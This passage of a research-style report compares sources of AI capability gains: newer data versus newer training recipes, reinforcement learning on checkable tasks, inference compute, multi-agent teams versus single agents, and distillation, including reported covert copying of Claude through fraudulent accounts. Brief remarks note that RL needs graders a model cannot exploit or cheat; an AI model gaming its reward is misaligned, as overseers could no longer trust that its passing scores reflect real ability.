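Millidge based this judgement on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran nearly that test in September 2026. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the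 heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Loss on different datasets isn't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0× efficiency gain and the newer recipes gave 3.7×.

The two gains overlap substantially, though Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Fully independent gains would multiply to about 44× over six years. When both changed together, efficiency rose 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15×, roughly a third as much. Even the top of the error range, 1.65× a year, gives only about 20×. For a lab already using the 2025 data, switching to the 2025 recipe multiplies efficiency by only about 1.25, while adding the 2025 data to the 2025 recipe multiplies it by about 4.

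The evidence that the two effects are independent was a regression on all 49 combinations of data and recipe, in which a data effect plus a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Such a regression can fit well overall and still be wrong for the newest data combined with the newest recipe, and each combination had only one training run. It also adds effects in benchmark points, while the headline gains are ratios of compute. Data still accounts for the larger gain whichever of the two is counted first, but the separate figures of 12.0× and 3.7× shouldn't be read as shares of one total.

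Patel and Han caution that the result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from clean text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that similarly found that filtering helps at low compute but eventually hurts as compute grows. Patel and Han also think model research was valuable mainly because it made huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That benefit barely shows up in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and they left out synthetic data and new expert-written material. Most of the collections they used are different selections from the same web archive, so the gains from selecting better text are finite.

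Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues at somewhat larger scales, between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. In that work, most older web datasets were within 3× of each other in efficiency, while the best new one was claimed to give a 10× gain. A large data effect is therefore plausible beyond tiny models, but nobody has published the same comparison near the frontier.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

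Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from training done after pretraining. The central method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's answers. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer, and training then favours the solutions that reach that answer. Over many problems, behaviours that lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, become more common.

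If all sixteen attempts at a task fail, there is no success to reinforce, and if all sixteen succeed, there is little left to learn. Useful tasks are therefore near the edge of what the model can do, and they become too easy as it improves. The lab then needs harder ones, each with a grader that the model can't exploit. The lab is still limited by data, but the scarce data is tasks rather than text. Millidge describes labs paying for near-perfect replicas of shopping and travel websites for agents to practise on.

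The timing of the recent acceleration fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three measures, the best description was two straight lines, one for models without long reasoning and one, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't trained for much. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

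Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 index points a year and other models 6. When the first reasoning models launched in September 2024, their trend line was already nearly 5 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace. This gap may explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the break to April 2024, months before any reasoning model came out. That analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, which would place the break too early if there was a jump. Consistent with this, the two lines from the newer analysis cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards.

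These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Within a few months, labs began using more of it, letting models write long reasoning traces, and spending more on inference. Epoch AI also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison between reasoning models and others is largely a comparison between two periods.

### How returns to reinforcement learning scale

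Pretraining has scaling laws that hold across many orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning has weaker ones so far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two. One, from Khatri and colleagues, is an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the resulting performance, R₀ is the starting performance and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Under the other law, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance, which gives a straight line when compute is plotted on a log scale.

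Both laws fit the measured data almost perfectly, because few training runs get near the ceiling, but only one implies that returns eventually run out. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and they were less reliable in coding and planning. A twofold range is far too short to settle which law holds at the frontier.

Some evidence suggests that these gains also depend on scale. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size follows a power law in training compute, so a lab can't choose the model and the RL budget separately without losing efficiency. The best algorithm can also change with the budget. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods across more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well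 an attempt is going, while GRPO instead compares attempts with each other. The critic was worth the extra compute on small budgets, but on large ones GRPO could match PPO with less compute, so a lab that tested only at small scale might pick the wrong method for a large run. However, Forethought finds no conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning as a whole is scale-dependent, and nobody has produced a clean curve like the one for Transformers and LSTMs.

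### Inference compute

A lab can also raise performance by letting a finished model work longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Toby Ord that, for a task the model can already solve with enough attempts or thought, extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, and a lab pays for training only once, while it pays for inference on every task.

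Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving once they had thought for about as long as they ever had in training. Newer models keep improving beyond that point, at least in some domains, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Tillman sets the limit at the task size that covers 99% of training compute, so that one unusually long training task doesn't distort the comparison. Labs seem to have learned to exceed this limit only within the past year. Compute extrapolation probably works best in areas like mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check whether it is making progress.

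How long the faster pace lasts depends on which of these methods caused it. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning could probably keep scaling at its recent speed for not much more than another year. It also suggests that if inference was the main driver, as Ord believes, progress would soon fall back to its pre-2024 rate. Epoch AI replies to Ord that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so capabilities that need expensive inference today may soon be cheap. Too little data on reinforcement learning has been published to settle the question.

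### What a lab can do without anyone else's model

Most of these gains don't require access to another company's model. The Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and mixture-of-experts designs are all public, and a lab needs chips and skilled engineers to use them. Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours on export-limited chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful ones. DeepSeek reduced its computing needs with mixture-of-experts, a memory-saving form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, none of which involves querying a rival's model. The two companies also used different data, so these methods don't explain the whole gap.

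A lab can also do much of the data work on its own. It can collect web pages, train its own filter and hire experts. In reinforcement learning, its own model makes the attempts and a program grades them. It can run extra inference on its own chips. The clearest exception is synthetic data from a stronger model, which can replace some of the expert work. Such data may also help a weak model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

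Resources are likely to be the harder constraint for a lab working on its own. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete, frontier-level post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of its requirements, much as pretraining was at the beginning of 2023. Lambert thinks a lot of funding and commitment could solve this.

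## Connecting models while they work

A group of models working on one task can outperform a single model because of how the group divides, compares and checks the work, or simply because it uses more inference compute. Most of the debate about connecting models is over how to tell these two causes apart.

### Voting, delegating and debating

The simplest arrangement is repeated sampling with a vote. A program puts one question to a model several times, with enough randomness that the answers vary, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability

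0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

or 64.8%, and a majority of five is right 68.3% of the time. The gain depends entirely on independence. Five solvers that always err together stay at 60%, and five that do so on half the questions reach about 64%. Voting can also hurt. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right less than 32% of the time.

A reliable checker helps far more than a vote. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, five independent attempts fail only when all five are wrong. When each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the success rate is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Programmers can use test suites as checkers. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language that lets software verify every step, so a team of agents can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes. Most other work has no such checker, and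 a model used as a judge makes mistakes too.

In another arrangement, a lead agent splits up the task and hands the parts to subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes one example. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context window (the text a model can take in at once), because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents that search in parallel, each in its own context window, and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether to run another round, and a separate agent adds the citations. Early versions delegated badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question, and in one case two subagents did the same search on current supply chains while another looked into the 2021 car-chip shortage.

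In a debate, several agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds a vote or a judge settles the result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of when this works. Let p be the share of agents that are right. In each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Accuracy then changes by

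(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% gains 6 points in the first round, while a group that starts at 80% loses 2, because it has more correct answers to talk itself out of. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, which is unlikely to be quite true.

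Routing sends each question to the model expected to handle it best. In the simplest version, only one model answers, and *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) points out that the result can't be better than what that model can do. More elaborate routers also combine answers. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that looks like a single model to the customer. Inside it, a language model picks workers from a pool of other companies' models, gives them roles and instructions, has some of the outputs verified, and writes the final answer.

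Long-running teams combine all of these over hours or days, and small errors add up. A chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a perfect checker allowed one retry per step, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the whole chain about 97.5%. Communication also uses tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as using about 2m, since one agent writes it and another reads it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested agent teams on application development and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, both total token use and token use per agent rose. However, a team that uses more tokens may still build better software.

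### The case for connection

The idea that progress would come from systems more than from single models was already popular in 2024. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an essay on AIhub, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound system as one with several interacting parts, such as multiple calls to models, search tools or other software. They observed that these systems were producing more and more of the best results and expected them to remain the best way to get the most out of AI.

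*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Today's models can solve doctoral-level problems but fail at trivial ones. If agents can pass each task to whichever agent does it best, one agent's gaps matter less. A group can also get around the limits of a single context window or set of tools.

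There is also an economic argument that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialist models and somebody will build software to coordinate them. Digital agents can exchange information faster than human organisations can, and a coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of management. On this view, a better coordinating program could produce a sudden jump in capability without a new model.

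*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came more from larger social groups, language, writing and institutions than from individual brains. It says the next leap will come from billions of people and even more agents working together, and that the idea of a single machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, listing large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside further scaling, new paradigms and recursive improvement.

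These arguments are about what could happen, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is meant more for future networks than present ones. In their main example, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator writes the report. No single agent can do all of this, but only because each has different tools. The example gives no reason to think that one model with all the tools would do worse.

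Evans and colleagues do cite experimental evidence, from a study that two of them co-wrote with others. It found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a conversation within a single reasoning trace, in which different perspectives questioned and corrected each other. Strengthening this pattern improved accuracy on hard problems, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made the pattern more common. This supports the idea that argument helps reasoning, but it also suggests that a single model can learn to produce the argument by itself.

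### Giving one agent the same budget

In one of the best-known results in favour of teams, Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on its internal research test. For example, the team could find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent, searching step by step, could not.

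The comparison didn't hold compute equal. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. A team is therefore a way to use more inference compute, which is useful if one agent can't use that many tokens productively, but no separate source of capability is needed to explain the gain.

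In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens. Each question required linking several facts. They tested four models, Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows accuracy for the single agent and three of the teams, averaged over the models and two question sets.

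| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Planner, then workers in sequence | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team has room for useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens, the single agent outscores the teams on average, but by 10,000, debate and judging have almost caught up. On Gemini 2.5 Pro they score slightly higher than the single agent, though within the margin of error. The token budgets were only roughly matched, because the models could stop well short of the limit and Google's interface doesn't report thinking tokens exactly.

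Tran and Kiela also have a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Since M contains nothing about Y that wasn't already in C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing messages can lose information but can't create it, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models aren't ideal readers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proves a related result, notes that a limited model can still benefit from more computation on the same information, and that debate is one way to do that computation. The theorem therefore can't settle which approach is better at equal cost.

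It does suggest that teams should help when a single agent uses its context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text that Qwen3 received. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

A team of agents that scores lower overall than a single agent can still solve problems the single agent misses. On one set of 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124, only the sequential team on 72, and both on 265. Always trusting the right one would have raised the score from the single agent's 33% to 39%, but it is hard to know which to trust on a given question.

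Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies to see how much the choice of comparison matters. Many papers compare a team with a single quick answer, although a vote over several answers is usually better and needs no communication. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat a vote. In the clearest case, a study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

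Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than votes or budget-matched single agents. This is weak evidence about teams in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The audit also includes Tran and Kiela's work, so it isn't fully independent support for their findings.

A new experiment in the same paper shows one way debate can fail. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. But the debaters unanimously gave a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Debate removed the independence that makes voting work, which made agreement a misleading sign of correctness.

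### Tasks that suit a team

All of the above concerns questions with short answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that use tools over many steps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the other three, they worked under a lead agent, debated as equals, or combined the two. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's average score.

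| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

The average change was −0.3%, but there were very large effects in both directions. In financial analysis, the kind of task Tomašev and colleagues used as their example, one agent could study news and regulation while others examined company filings and operations. A single agent went through the same sources in sequence and didn't cover enough of them. In Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the diorite in the grid, and craft. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory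 that every agent could already see.

The worst results mostly came from the design in which agents worked separately. A program joined their outputs together without any voting or checking, so the poor results aren't evidence against repeated sampling.

Kim and colleagues say they matched total compute, but judging by their figures, the match was loose. A single agent took about 7 turns on average, and the teams took between 11 and 44. The single agent also had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens on the paper's scale, compared with 13.6 to 42.4 for teams whose success rates were similar or lower, so the teams must have used more tokens. The extra compute makes the teams' poor results more convincing, but it may also account for some of their gain in financial analysis. It would hardly explain, though, why the same teams did so badly in Minecraft.

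### Different models or copies of the best one

Whether a team needs other companies' models depends on how much it gains from using a mix of models. Early evidence favoured mixing. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested a system in which several models answer a question and another model combines their answers, and found that using different models consistently gave better results.

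*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different comparison. On an instruction-following test, six answers from six different models, combined by a seventh model call, won 59.1% of comparisons with a reference answer, while six answers from the best of those models, combined in the same way, won 65.7%. Variety and answer quality both helped, but adding weaker models lowered the average quality by more than the variety was worth.

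They also tried three small specialists in general knowledge, code and mathematics. For each subject, six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures. In code, the specialist scored 50.8% and the best mixture 47.0%. Someone had to choose the right specialist for each subject, which is routing, so this is weaker evidence against using different models than it seems. On a test that combined all three subjects, two of the mixtures were very slightly ahead.

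Combining models with complementary strengths can work better than combining copies of the best one. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a mix chosen this way scored 81.2% on a reasoning test, compared with 78.6% for copies of the best model and 80.1% for a mix of all available models. In another test, without that best model in the pool, the chosen mix scored 49.8%, compared with 38.0% for copies of the best remaining model. Variety seems to help more when no model in the group is outstanding.

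Gains from combining frontier models have been small. *BioEVAL* (2026) searched for the best five-model vote on 359 bioengineering questions, which scored 92.5%, against 90.0% for the best single model. The real gain is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the five models using the same questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) calculated that a perfect router, which always picks the best answer from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, would have raised the score from 88.4% to 92.8%. A real router would sometimes pick a worse answer, so it would gain less.

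*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports a much larger potential gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a perfect router among four models would have beaten the best one by 27.8 points at a moderate thinking budget. Luck probably accounts for part of that. GPQA questions have four options, so if four models guessed at random, at least one would be right 68% of the time. A perfect router would therefore score 68% even with models that knew nothing, compared with 25% for each model alone.

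When models are combined, how they were trained appears to matter more than which company made them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of forecasting, found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro added at most 0.6 points to the better model's score, because the two made similar forecasts. Including a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned for the task, added about 2.7 points, and the best mixture gave it more than half the weight. The most useful addition in this case was therefore a model that can be used without access to a rival's API.

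Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on web research. With a lead agent, the mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. In debates, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member.

*Sakana Fugu* makes the boldest recent claim for mixing models. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its orchestrator beats each of the main models it draws on, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in a range of applications. It also reports that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which are not in its pool. But the announcement doesn't compare Fugu's compute use with that of the other models, and most of the rival scores come from the companies that made those models. It also doesn't compare Fugu with a team of the same size built from copies of the best model in the pool, so the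 result could come from variety, good coordination or using more compute on each question.

### When the single model gets better

Some evidence suggests that teams lose their advantage as models improve, which they shouldn't if connection is the main driver of progress. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. In Kim and colleagues' test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debates among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro worked best with fewer. Tran and Kiela compared successive Gemini models without a token limit and found that single agents and sequential teams both improved, but the teams never gained a consistent lead.

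Kim and colleagues also estimate a threshold, finding that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The direction is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to correct while the team needs just as much coordination. The 45% figure is much less certain, because it comes from dividing one regression coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The effect is also only suggestive after they adjust for having just six benchmarks. In the table above, office tasks are well over the threshold and still improved slightly with the best team, while command-line tasks are under it and barely improved.

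Even with such a threshold, teams could still be useful, because people give better models harder tasks, where the models may again succeed less than half the time. Stronger models may also be better at working together. Anthropic said in 2025 that its agents were not yet great at delegating to one another in real time, and expected teams to gain as that changed. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on fairly short tasks, and their strongest models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all from 2025. Their results are a poor guide to what a hundred copies of a late-2026 model can do in a week with a proof checker.

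Connecting models can also lead to better single models over time. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, suggests watching compound systems for early signs of what future frontier models will be able to do. The arguments inside reasoning traces fit this pattern, because developers first got models to check answers by running several of them, and a single model now does some of that checking itself. In such cases, the connected models had an advantage only until developers trained a single model to do similar work.

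### What a limit on calls between companies would reach

A lab that owns a model can load the weights onto as many of its chips as it likes and run a copy on each. The copies send messages over the lab's own network, so no API account or other company is involved. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using copies of one model, since they are less likely to work against each other. Every arrangement in this section works with copies except routing between different models, which a lab can also do if it has several models of its own. Anthropic's research team used two Claude models.

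A limit on calls between companies' models would therefore not affect most of the model teams a frontier lab runs. The lab could no longer add a rival's model to its teams, but doing so seems to be worth a few points at best when its own model is among the strongest. It could replace some of the lost variety by training its own models in different ways or adding an open-weight model. The number of chips the lab can spare for inference does limit its teams.

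Companies such as Sakana AI would lose much more. Fugu depends on other companies' models, and without them it would lose both their basic capability and the benefit of combining them. Sakana AI presents Fugu as protection against losing access, mentioning export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and says it can route around any one provider that cuts it off. That works if a single provider withdraws, but not if all the leading ones do. The company plans to add open models and more of its own, which would reduce its dependence on the leading labs but might also weaken Fugu.

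Routers also make it harder to keep a capability from customers by withholding one model. If Sakana AI's figures are right, a company outside the leading labs coordinated publicly available models to match ones that were not public. Anthropic could not prevent this by refusing every request for Fable 5, because the requests went to other models, two of them from other companies.

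## Training one model on another model's outputs

A system such as Sakana AI's Fugu can use another company's model only while that company allows it. Distillation has a more lasting effect, because once a student model has learned a skill, its developer can keep using the student, publish it or build on it, even if the teacher becomes unavailable.

### What the student receives

The original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 8% to "Sydney" and 2% to everything else. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

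loss = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, q(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(v) is the student's. An ordinary text would contain only the word "Canberra". From the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is a small historical example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT. That is a 33-fold reduction in compute for a developer who already has BERT, but one starting from nothing would have to train both models, which would take 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

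API customers can't usually see a model's full probabilities, so most distillation today uses text. Lambert prefers to call this synthetic data (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*). The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. If the developer kept every answer, the student would on average move towards the same target as in the formula, but it would need more data because each answer shows only the tokens the teacher picked.

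An answer alone to a mathematics problem teaches the student model little about how to solve the next one. A reasoning trace also contains the steps that lead to the answer, so the student can learn when to split a problem up or check a result. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. This is why several leading labs now hide or summarise their models' traces.

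The teacher can also grade the student's answers against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning (RL) uses the score as its reward. The student then trains on its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the scores. This could help with work that no program can check, such as a legal memo. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs gain much this way from the strongest American models, because grading during RL is messy and those models cost too much to call so often.

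Labs routinely distill their own models. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from its larger ones, and frontier labs keep some models internal just to generate training data. A company that copies a rival's model uses much the same technique, but without the rival's consent. Anthropic calls such copying illicit when it is covert and on an industrial scale. The law is less clear. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a Chinese compliance professional who said that neither China nor the US has a workable legal definition of distillation.

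### What the student still needs

A student model needs pretraining before it can learn much from a teacher model's outputs. In early 2025, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the distillation data at around 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had already pretrained those models on trillions of tokens.

Lambert says distilled text is mainly used in supervised fine-tuning and the training just before it, where a dataset might have about a million prompts. Getting good prompts is often the hardest part. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run a lot of RL. Most RL compute goes into generating attempts. The student has to generate these itself rather than get them from a rival's API, because the algorithm works by changing how likely the student is to repeat them.

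*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren Millidge, 2026) describes distilled text as a "cold start", a quick way to get the first successes that RL needs. But a lab can get those successes without a teacher model. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 from a plain base model, using only RL on checkable tasks. This version was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it worked. A lab can also sample many answers from its own model, train on the best ones and repeat, which takes more compute. Millidge thinks the real bottlenecks include building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on.

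### Can a student pass its teacher?

The loss in the formula is lowest when p equals q for every token. Training a student only to imitate therefore pushes it toward copying the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, though a smaller student usually can't match the teacher that closely. Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and the students DeepSeek trained from it. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is the graduate-level science test.

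| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores almost as well as its teacher on MATH, but 24 points lower on the harder AIME problems. The size column is also misleading for R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total but activates 37 billion for each token. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

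Checking the teacher's outputs can allow the student to surpass the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem on 10% of its attempts. A perfect copy would also succeed 10% of the time. But if the developer collects 16 attempts at each problem and keeps only those that pass an automatic check, about 81% of the problems will have at least one passing attempt (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The student then trains only on correct solutions and may well become more reliable than its teacher. If the teacher never succeeds, this filtering leaves no solutions to train on. The student would then have to find a solution through its own attempts, and RL can reinforce one as soon as it appears.

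Lambert gives Claude Sonnet as a real example. At one point, probably with version 3.5, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. He is interpreting Anthropic's training as an outsider, though, and Sonnet 3.5 was newer than the Opus it beat, so other improvements may have contributed.

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. OpenThoughts and Olmo 3, two leading open projects, have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and often a smaller, unexpected model works best. Sometimes a teacher's outputs even make the student worse. A developer trying to catch up therefore can't count on matching the newest frontier model just by training on its outputs.

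### The reported scale of copying

Most of the public evidence on copying comes from one of the companies affected. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

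The counts in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are far higher.

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
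| Zhipu | none reported | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which the US think tank SCSP published in October, gives a much lower total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP used only Anthropic's February figures and a June disclosure in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. The June count covers 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the September count and the two can't be added. SCSP cautions that all of these are allegations by the provider and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

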